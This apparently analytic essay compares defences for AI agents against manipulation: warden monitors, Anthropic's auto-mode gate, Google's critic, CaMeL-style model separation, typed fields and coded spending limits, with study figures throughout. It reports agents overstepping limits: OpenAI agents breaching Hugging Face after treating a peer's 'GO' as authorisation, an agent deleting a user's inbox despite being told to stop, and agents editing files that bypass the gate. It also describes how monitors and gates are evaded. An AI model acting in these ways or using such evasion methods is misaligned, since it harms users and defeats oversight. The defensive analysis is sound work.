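The finding that weak wardens do nearly as well as strong ones should also be read with caution. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models watch 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. The models saw each conversation a few messages at a time, along with public information about the property. At each stage they could let the conversation continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop the conversation. In the table, any of the last three counts as stepping in.

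| Model | Stepped in during scams | Stepped in during honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

The Qwen model would have been useless as a warden, and the Llama model would have been worse, because it stepped in more often when the conversation was honest than when it was not. Yet COAX-Bench used the same Llama model as one of its weak wardens.

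The two tests require a model to notice different things. A COAX-Bench adversary must argue for its goal over several turns, and the warden's instructions list the kinds of pressure the adversary is likely to use. In the housing test, there may be no pressure. A contact may be a real letting agent with no connection to the flat on offer, which a model can discover only by comparing the agent's claims with the public information. When Xu and colleagues made the scams' wording more obviously suspicious without changing the underlying deception, the Llama model stepped in 32.5% of the time, up from 17.5% with neutral wording. Sonnet identified the deception equally well with either wording.

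Even Sonnet often gave the wrong reason. In the 60 scams where the contact had no control over the property, it stepped in 51 times, but its first warning correctly identified the problem in only 16. COAX-Bench would count a badly reasoned warning as a success if the target made the right choice. An agent that can look things up might check the wrong record because of such a warning, find nothing wrong, and pay.

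A small warden can detect plenty of warning signs when a customer invents a manager's promise and shouts about a deadline, but very few when the customer makes the same false claim in a calm, friendly message. A warden for the shop would therefore need a strong model or access to the order records, preferably both.

### The adviser as an influence on the acting model

A warden protects a target by persuading it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that such a monitor adds a second layer of persuasion, which someone with other interests could turn against the people it is supposed to protect. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, although it had misled some of them about honest advice.

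*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how an adviser affects the performance of newer and stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without an adviser, they succeeded about 71% of the time on average. A helpful adviser that knew the right answers raised this by 19.9 points, while a malicious adviser lowered it by 40.6 points. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but all six models did worse with the malicious adviser.

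COAX-Bench used the weakest model in each family as its target, so it can't show whether a warden would help a leading model. The results from Robinson and colleagues suggest that strong models would still act on a warden's advice, and that a bad adviser could do more damage than a good one prevents. A warden could do this damage without being malicious. If it believed the customer's story about the manager, it could repeat the story to the acting model, which might give it more weight because it came from the warden.

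Robinson and colleagues describe a real case of one agent swaying another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had written in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran the code.

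The acting model can limit the harm from bad advice by rating the advice before deciding whether to follow it. When Robinson and colleagues asked models to do this, the models reliably rated helpful proposals above harmful ones. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how far to trust the adviser, then weighed that trust against the model's own ability at the task. This restored most of the performance lost to malicious advice and kept much of the gain from good advice. A shop could check its warden's notes the same way, though this would add another step to every decision.

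The adversaries in COAX-Bench had instructions only to persuade the target, not to get past a warden, so the 12.3% may be too low for an adaptive attacker. The warden also reads everything the adversary writes. If a message persuades the warden too, it gives no warning, and the acting model proceeds as if it had no warden. Hiding the persuasive text from the warden would remove that risk, but the warden needs the conversation to produce its warnings.

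## The case for a gate that sees only the request and the action

A gate only has to check whether the person in charge wants the action the agent is about to take, whereas a warden has to work out whether anyone is manipulating the agent. Engineers at Anthropic and Google have built gates on the view that a gate works best when it isn't given the arguments for the action.

A warden has to read the manipulator's story and may fall for it too. A gate that sees only "refund $600, order 4417" never reads the story, so the manipulator needs an action that looks acceptable by itself. The harm also comes from the action itself, so the shop loses the same money whether its agent believed a lie, misread the order or obeyed an instruction hidden in a repair report. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions and argues that the gate doesn't need to know which one applies, because the remedy is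 always to block the action.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 and has since changed some details. Most actions never reach the gate. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow a particular command, forbid it or require confirmation. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python program, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the gate. It then lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit most files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.

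Everything else goes to the gate, including operating-system commands, requests to websites, and work the agent hands to other agents. The gate is a general-purpose Claude model with a long set of instructions. The instructions require it to judge what a command would actually do, so a harmful step inside a script counts as if the agent had run it openly. They list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, switching off security logs and skipping a required review. The gate must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

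A user can override some of these blocks. Anthropic's configuration guide separates hard rules, which always apply, from soft rules, which do not apply if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" therefore authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

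The gate works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks, the model reads the same text again, with the final instruction changed to have it reason before deciding. The system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading, so the second stage adds little computation beyond the reasoning.

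When the second stage also blocks, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction not to work around it, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user to decide, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In March, runs with no user present ended at that limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try again.

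### What the gate does not read

The gate receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive tool results or the agent's prose, in which the agent might claim that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. Claude Code also removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its commands, leaving only the part that will run.

Anthropic argues that the gate can usually do without tool results, and gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The gate never sees the file, but it can still block a command that sends passwords to an address the user didn't mention. A planted instruction succeeds only if it misleads the agent into proposing a command that looks both safe and wanted to the gate, which never read the instruction.

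Anthropic's engineers also tried giving the gate the agent's prose and the tool results, and it did worse on their collection of 52 real overreaching actions. They suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame the decision. When they withheld the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the gate missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. These tests give modest support for withholding the agent's reasons, since the collection is small and the engineers give no figures for the comparisons.

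OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its programming agent. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a Codex reviewer that reads the agent's messages as well as the user's and can open relevant files, such as a test script the agent wants to run. The reviewer can therefore check what an unfamiliar script does, but it also reads text that a manipulator may have influenced.

A gate that doesn't see tool results often can't tell where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the gate doesn't know whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. A banking task used in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) poses the same problem. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, and the notice raises it from 1,100 to 1,200. Auto mode allowed a payment of 1,200 and refused payments of 0 and 0.01.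 A gate can reject a rent of 0 as implausible, but it could not reliably tell whether the rent should be 1,200 or 1,250, because the correct figure is in a notice it hasn't read.

Anthropic has since given the gate some of the missing facts, partly after red-teaming by Apollo Research. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and passes the results to the gate. These additions are consistent with the original argument against showing the gate text that a manipulator could have written, because facts that trusted software looks up are much harder to forge.

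### Google's version in the browser

Google uses a similar gate in Chrome, whose agent can browse and shop for a user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the User Alignment Critic. If the user asks for a T-shirt, one Gemini model reads the shop's pages and proposes an action, such as putting a shirt in the cart. The critic, a separate Gemini model, decides whether that action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the first model, which can revise its plan or, after repeated failures, hand control back to the user.

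Parker claims only that a web page cannot poison the critic directly. A page can still influence the details of the action, because they come from a model that has read it. In its guidance for other developers, Google (2026) recommends that such a critic compare the user's prompt with the tool's name and arguments (the values the agent passes to it), and check that any personal information in those arguments is strictly necessary. The second check could catch an agent that takes the right action but gives away too much personal information.

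Google has not published results showing how well the critic works. Parker mentions automated attacks whose success rates guide engineering changes, but doesn't report the rates. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but also gives no figures. The public evidence for this kind of gate therefore comes mostly from auto mode.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

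In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, the 52 overreaching actions that employees had refused or reviewers had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
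| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms by a factor of about twenty but more than doubled the misses. It reviews only actions that the first stage has stopped, so it can release those but can't catch any that the first stage let through. Adding it therefore can't lower the miss rate, however well the model reasons.

The trade-off was still good for programmers. The second stage released about 95% of the roughly 850 ordinary actions that the first stage had stopped. It also released about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had stopped. Its reasoning therefore distinguished harmless from harmful actions fairly well.

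Whether a shop should use the second stage depends on how much a missed harmful action costs. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions reaching the gate are harmful, and that the March rates apply. The first stage alone would stop about 9 harmful actions and 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would therefore catch one more harmful action but raise about 810 more false alarms. If clearing each alarm takes $2 worth of an employee's time, catching that extra action costs about $1,600. That is too much to prevent a $450 overpayment, but it could be worthwhile for an agent that signs contracts.

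The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it represents about 9 of only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. The data-leak result is based on many more cases, but Anthropic generated them for the test.

### Mistaking a remark for consent

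In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the gate treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic's engineers tried rewriting the gate's instructions to correct this, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

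Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested for such misunderstandings. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named an exact target, while others were as vague as a remark that an old job "could use attention". Each simulated system held items very similar to the target that the user had no authority to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authority.

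Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of the actions it let through, 51 were file edits that skipped the gate. The gate judged the other 91 harmful actions and missed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it judged. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used a model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Even so, their results show how badly the gate can do when it has to infer the limits of a vague request. Hiding tool results from the gate probably made this harder, since a list of jobs and owners would often have shown which job the user meant.

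The file edits point to a separate weakness. When the usual command for removing stored files was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect in the simulation. The agent wasn't trying to evade the gate, but the edit never went through it. A shop could make the same mistake by checking only its refund tool when the agent can also add store credit to a customer's account, so the gate has to cover every tool that can give money away.

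### No successes in 720 attempts

The best published result for auto mode comes from a test of prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against programming agents available in July 2026. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

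None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer switched on.

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 runs. The acting models had resisted almost every attack without help, which left the gate almost nothing to stop, so the result is better evidence for the single model than for the gate. The Codex figures are more informative about what a reviewer adds, because successful attacks fell from 137 runs to 42, a reduction of about 69%. But the Codex reviewer belongs to the design that lets the gate read the agent's own messages. The test never compared the two designs on the same acting model, so it isn't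 evidence for or against withholding those messages.

The comparison between companies has further limits. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so none of the tested models faced attacks tuned on it. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions. The test doesn't cover a newer version of OpenAI's reviewer, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

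Zero successes in a limited number of attempts can't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the 720 attempts for a given model were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, because the same model faces the same attack each time. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound rises to about 4%. The right bound is probably between these, and either one applies only to attacks like those in the test. The difference between 4% and nearly zero matters a great deal to a business whose agent meets thousands of hostile pages.

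Willison responded to the result by asking for more independent confirmation, and noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's separate comparison with human approvers. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode in 10 of 15 runs across three set-ups, according to Crosley's count in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison (2026) accepts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that this was not a classic prompt injection.

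### Testing the gate without the acting model

To test a gate on its own, researchers have to show it harmful actions that a careful acting model might never propose. Sharma and colleagues did this with 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. For each task, they prepared actions the user hadn't asked for, including actions that the benchmark's planted instructions tell the agent to take, and recorded whether each of five defences would allow them.

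Auto mode would have let through 74 of 581 attacks, or 12.7%. A list of the tools each task needed, with no check on how the agent used them, would have let through 99 of 609, or 16.3%. Auto mode's small lead is unimpressive, even though the list was built from the correct solutions. The classifier from another system, Permission Assistant, let through 25 of 609, or 4.1%, when it read only the user's request and the proposed action. This result supports limiting the gate to those two inputs better than anything in the Trajectory Labs test does.

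Permission Assistant's strictness reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for auto mode. The two gates guarded different acting models, so the comparison is rough. Sharma and colleagues also tested auto mode outside the programming work Anthropic designed it for, and could score it only on actions its agent proposed.

To get the agent to propose a chosen action, they had put the instruction in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action they presented. That is reasonable for a programmer's assistant, because a user who asks for a command presumably wants it, but it is a serious problem for a shop.

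### When the manipulator is the user

If the shop installed auto mode's gate unchanged, the gate would rely on the customer's messages to determine what the shop wants. It would see everything a dishonest customer wrote, but not the order record that disproves the lie by showing a price of $150, because that record is a tool result.

A specific request would strengthen the customer's position further. Auto mode's soft rules stop blocking an action when a user's message describes that exact action, as "refund $600 on order 4417" does. The most common miss in Anthropic's test came from reading too much into a vague remark. Here, the gate would interpret the request correctly but wrongly treat the customer as someone with authority over the shop's money.

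Anthropic's engineers dealt with a related problem in Claude Code. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the first's instructions as a user message, so anything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, while the gate can still see that an agent chose it and no user asked for it. A shop also needs to distinguish where a message appears from the authority of the person who wrote it.

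The shop should therefore define what its gate treats as an acceptable refund. Both refund rules would be hard rules that no customer's message could override, and trusted software would supply the order's history. Claude Code has a field for this. According to Anthropic's documentation, an application can use it to attach its own notes to a tool result for the gate to read. The shop could withhold the customer's messages from the gate altogether. Anthropic's gate blocked too many actions that users wanted when it couldn't see their messages, but a refund gate needs them less if the shop's rules and records determine what it may approve.

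With those changes, the gate would refuse the $600, and the agent might propose $150 instead. The gate would need more than the agent's earlier commands to detect that the $150 conflicts with the replacement. Those commands would show that the agent had ordered a shipment in the same conversation, but not whether the order went through, and they would not include a replacement that another agent booked the day before. If the gate had the shop's shipment record, it would refuse the $150 until someone cancelled the shipment.

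This gate would also refuse if a manager really had promised $600, unless the promise was on file. The customer would have to wait for a person to confirm it, which is a reasonable delay if it keeps strangers from setting their own refunds. The gate would not stop a customer who received the item intact, claimed that it was broken and asked for exactly $150, because the request would be within the limit and the records would show no replacement.

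## The case for separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Wardens and gates both need a model to judge correctly, either that a conversation is manipulative or that an action is unwanted. An attacker can keep trying until that judgement fails, which is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security. His alternative is to assume that strangers' text will fool the model that reads it, and to make sure that model can't do any damage.

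The second model then has a different job, which is to read dangerous text so that the acting model never has to. It can do this even if every trick in the text works on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to agents in general: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action.

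### One email task, two models

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in April 2023. Suppose a user tells an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The pattern handles the task in five steps.

1. The privileged model, which has the tools, reads the user's request and asks for the latest email. The controller, which is ordinary software, fetches the email and stores it under the label "email-1".
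2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address to be found in email-1. It has seen the label but not the email.
3. The controller replaces the label with the email's text and passes the request to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The quarantined model returns an address. The controller stores it as "address-1" and tells the privileged model only that the step is finished.
5. The privileged model asks to send the reminder to address-1. The controller fills in the real address and sends the message.

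Suppose a stranger wrote the latest email and hid an instruction in it to delete the user's mail. The quarantined model might try to obey, but it can't delete anything. It might return the instruction in place of an address, but the privileged model would still see only the label. The reminder would fail, but the mail would be safe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says an injection "can therefore add no call" to a tool.

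Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Just one feature that mistakenly passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model's output can still mislead the user, for example into pasting private data into a website.

### A false address in a sound plan

Another weakness of the pattern is that the stranger's email could cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's. Every step would then run as planned, and the stranger would receive the message. The harm would be serious if the message contained a confidential document, though minor if it were only a reminder.

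*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap by distinguishing control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values such as addresses and amounts reach those actions. The Dual LLM pattern keeps untrusted text from rewriting the control flow, but not from corrupting the values.

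In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified the false-address problem and presented CaMeL, a system they built to counter it. Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before it receives any outside data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

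According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

In the email task, the reminder's text came from the user, but the address came from an email that anyone could have written. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients would stop the program before it sent the reminder, and the system could then ask the user to confirm the address. The system doesn't need to check whether the address is false, because its origin is reason enough to stop.

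The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot make the agent take an action that isn't in the program, and cannot supply a value where the policy forbids values from that source. Both guarantees depend on developers labelling the sources correctly and writing policies that cover the harmful cases. Untrusted text can still distort a summary or affect which branch of the program runs.

The tracking must also have no gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL could lose track of a secret when a program skipped a step, and that retries could reveal a secret piece by piece. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps.

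### What the protection costs

The main test of these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated apps and plants malicious instructions in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but the paper notes that the benchmark's attacks are older than CaMeL and so weren't designed to beat it.

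The drop in tasks solved can be much larger. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies off, it solved 66.7% of the tasks with one model and 70.8% with the other, but with the policies on, it solved only 37.5% with either. These figures are rough because there are only 16 banking tasks, each run three times.

In the same runs, the policies added little protection against these attacks. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. The policies therefore prevented fewer than one attack in a hundred, and they kept almost half of the tasks from being completed. Separating the models had already stopped nearly all of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed an action that a plan for that task would not include. The policies would matter more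 against an attacker who concentrated on corrupting values.

Many tasks failed because the user wanted the agent to act on a document, for instance by paying a bill. A policy that refuses payment details from untrusted files blocks a genuine bill as well as a forged one. The agent that Garby and colleagues built lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular value. It solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't distinguish that attack from the task, because the user wanted the payment details to come from the file.

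A planner can also remove the protection by accident. In two runs without policies, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would do whatever the file requested, which gave the attacker control again.

### Plans for less predictable work

A program written in advance works best when the agent can foresee its steps. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that plan-first designs are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to revise its approach after seeing results.

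Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The split version completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. With five attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 57%. The claim that the design retains "up to 57%" of performance therefore holds only if something can pick out the successful attempt.

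The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. A deceptive page can lead the reader to report something false, which sends the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues tested two added checks, including an independent model that verified the reader's answer, but their attacks got past both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time and can selectively hide untrusted information from itself. The paper reports only a modest loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo. On computer-use tasks, however, Foerster and colleagues put FIDES's overhead at 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, because FIDES sends the planner the full history at every step.

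CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole sequence of actions. Nikolaou and colleagues added a checker that examines the complete plan before any tool runs. One of their sample rules forbids a payment if untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. Others require approval before a drastic step, or require the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. If a plan could break a rule, the checker produces an example of how, and the planner tries to repair the plan.

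Such a check could help the shop avoid contradictory actions. A rule against combining a refund and a replacement would reject any plan that contained both, before either action ran. Like the gate, the check would need the shipment record to catch a replacement from an earlier plan.

### Six patterns and a customer-service chatbot

Most agents don't need CaMeL's full machinery. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which differ in how much untrusted text can influence.

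| Pattern | How it contains untrusted text | What a manipulator can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the manipulator writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside data | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
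| Dual LLM | The acting model handles outside text only through labels | The values behind the labels |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | The values in the program, unless a policy forbids it |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's message after turning it into a specific request | The request itself |

CaMeL is the leading example of the fifth pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead suggest the action selector and context minimization for a customer-service chatbot, because the customer may be the attacker and most of the other patterns don't stop manipulation in the user's own message. In their example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the message into a database search for current offers, deletes the message, and writes its reply from the search results.

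Their chatbot can also do only what customers could do themselves on the website, such as filing a return or cancelling an order. This rule would already have ruled out the $600 refund, since a sensible returns page wouldn't allow a $600 refund on a $150 order.

### The refund request as a form

The shop could have its reader fill in a form for each message. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader pass the acting model numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that even a 30-character limit on names would be safe, because an attacker could fit a suggestion into the name.

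The shop's form might have three fields.

| Field | Values the software accepts | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | One of the customer's own orders | 4417 |
| Amount requested | Whole dollars, from 0 to 1,000 | 600 |
| Reason | Arrived broken, wrong item, never arrived, changed mind, other | Arrived broken |

Software checks the entries and gives them to the planner, along with the order record and the shop's rules. No field has room for the manager's promise or the deadline, so the planner receives only a request for $600 on a $150 order from the customer's message. It could still make a mistake, but not because of flattery or time pressure from the customer.

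The customer's remaining influence has a measurable limit. *L3M* (2026) describes a reader that can return only one of three words, which gives a hostile web page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the acting model. If the shop's customer has two orders, the form has 2 × 1,001 × 5 = 10,010 possible versions, so the customer's limit is log₂ 10,010, or about 13 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store two letters. The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm the customer can do, however, since a single bit can decide whether the shop gives a refund.

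About 10 of the 13 bits come from the amount, which the planner hardly needs. The shop could remove that field and base the refund on the price in its own records. A policy like CaMeL's could enforce this by blocking any payment whose amount came from the customer.

Jacob and colleagues tested typed fields on three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed with typed fields | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with typed fields |
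|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because they needed only a few scores or time slots. Bug reports contain useful explanations that don't fit into fields, and the third agent lost about a third of its fixes. Routine refunds are probably more like scheduling, and disputes more like bug reports.

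### Honest requests that don't fit, and lies that do

If another customer's item arrived broken and leaked onto a rug, and a manager really had promised $600 to cover both, the reader would fill in the form exactly as it did for the manipulator, and the planner would offer $150. An employee who read the message would immediately understand how the two cases differ.

The shop could have the reader choose "other" for such cases and send them to a person. It could also add a yes-or-no field for whether the customer mentions an earlier promise. If the answer is "yes", the software would look for a record of the promise, without passing the customer's account to the planner. But good fields are hard to design. The bug-fixing form needed considerable testing, and it still lost many fixes even with about fifty categories of bug.

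Replying to the customer raises a related problem, because the planner doesn't receive the customer's story and so can't respond to it. If the reader writes the reply, the customer may get it to write that $600 is on the way, and the shop may have to keep that promise even though the reader has no tools. In the calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built, a separate model that has no contact with the reader writes the emails from the planner's decision. The shop could do the same, but its replies would then leave much of what the customer wrote unanswered.

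Like the gate, typed fields don't stop a plausible lie, such as a false report that a $150 item arrived broken. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such deception. Their shopping agent could reduce the effect of one dishonest review by taking the median score of all the product's reviews. But the shop has only one person's account of what was in the parcel, so it would have to ask for the item back.

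### When the user is the manipulator

All these guarantees concern instructions hidden in untrusted data. Nikolaou and colleagues state that CaMeL's threat model treats the user's request and the developer's instructions as trusted. A shop can't assume that its customers' requests are trustworthy.

If the shop installed CaMeL unchanged, the customer's message would be the task, so the whole story, including the manager and the deadline, would go to the model that writes the program. If the story led that model to write a program refunding $600, the amount would be tagged as coming from a trusted user. A policy that blocks only untrusted values would then allow the payment without breaking CaMeL's guarantee. A policy that compared the refund with the price paid would stop it, but that is a spending limit, which works just as well without separate models.

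Even an honest user can bring in hostile text by copying it from elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues note that such text then carries the wrong label from the start, and every later check relies on that label. The form avoids this problem because the planner takes its task from the shop, not the customer.

The split also doesn't settle what the planner should do when its own goals conflict. Suppose an honest customer reports a broken item on a form, and the planner books a replacement because it costs less than a refund. The customer would rather have the money, so they request $150 on a second form, and the planner pays that too. The shop has both refunded the sale and replaced the item, although no persuasive text reached the planner. Separating the models doesn't provide the shipment record or the binding rule that would have prevented this.

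## The case for fixed limits and human approval

The shop could have prevented the double payment with a few lines of ordinary code that refuse a refund on any order already replaced. Supporters of fixed limits would require code like this, or a person, to approve every costly action, so that no model makes the final decision. A warden, a gate or a separate reader can make a bad payment less likely, but none of them limits how much the shop loses if they all fail.

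The limit has to work outside the model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the model required her approval before the agent could delete a message.

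### Google's refund agent

In August 2026, Google published a refund agent designed on the assumption that customers will sometimes trick the model. Google's article, by Saboo and Dong, describes a demonstration with a few prepared attacks and gives no success rates, though Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* calls it a test.

The agent reads a return request, writes a short program to calculate any restocking deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt. In the main example, a customer with a damaged $149 order demands $10,000. The customer also asks the agent to run a program that would print the server's settings, which can include secret keys. Saboo and Dong put three layers of protection around the model.

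The first is a digital signature on every change to the database. Each agent has its own secret key, which stays inside protected hardware. The agent's software uses the key to sign the details of a refund, and the database checks the signature before accepting the entry. If someone later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit program raises an alert. But a manipulated agent could still produce a valid signature for a $10,000 refund, because the signature shows only which agent made the entry and that nobody has altered it.

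The second layer isolates the programs the agent writes. They run with little memory, a five-second time limit and no network connection, so a program written at a customer's request can't send the server's secrets to an outside address. This protects the server, but an agent can overpay a customer without running any program.

The third layer is a gateway that applies fixed rules to text before it reaches the model and to actions before they reach the database. It blocks card numbers, secret keys and some common jailbreak phrases. It also enforces a transaction limit, which stops the $10,000 refund even if the model has approved it.

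### Why a coded limit holds

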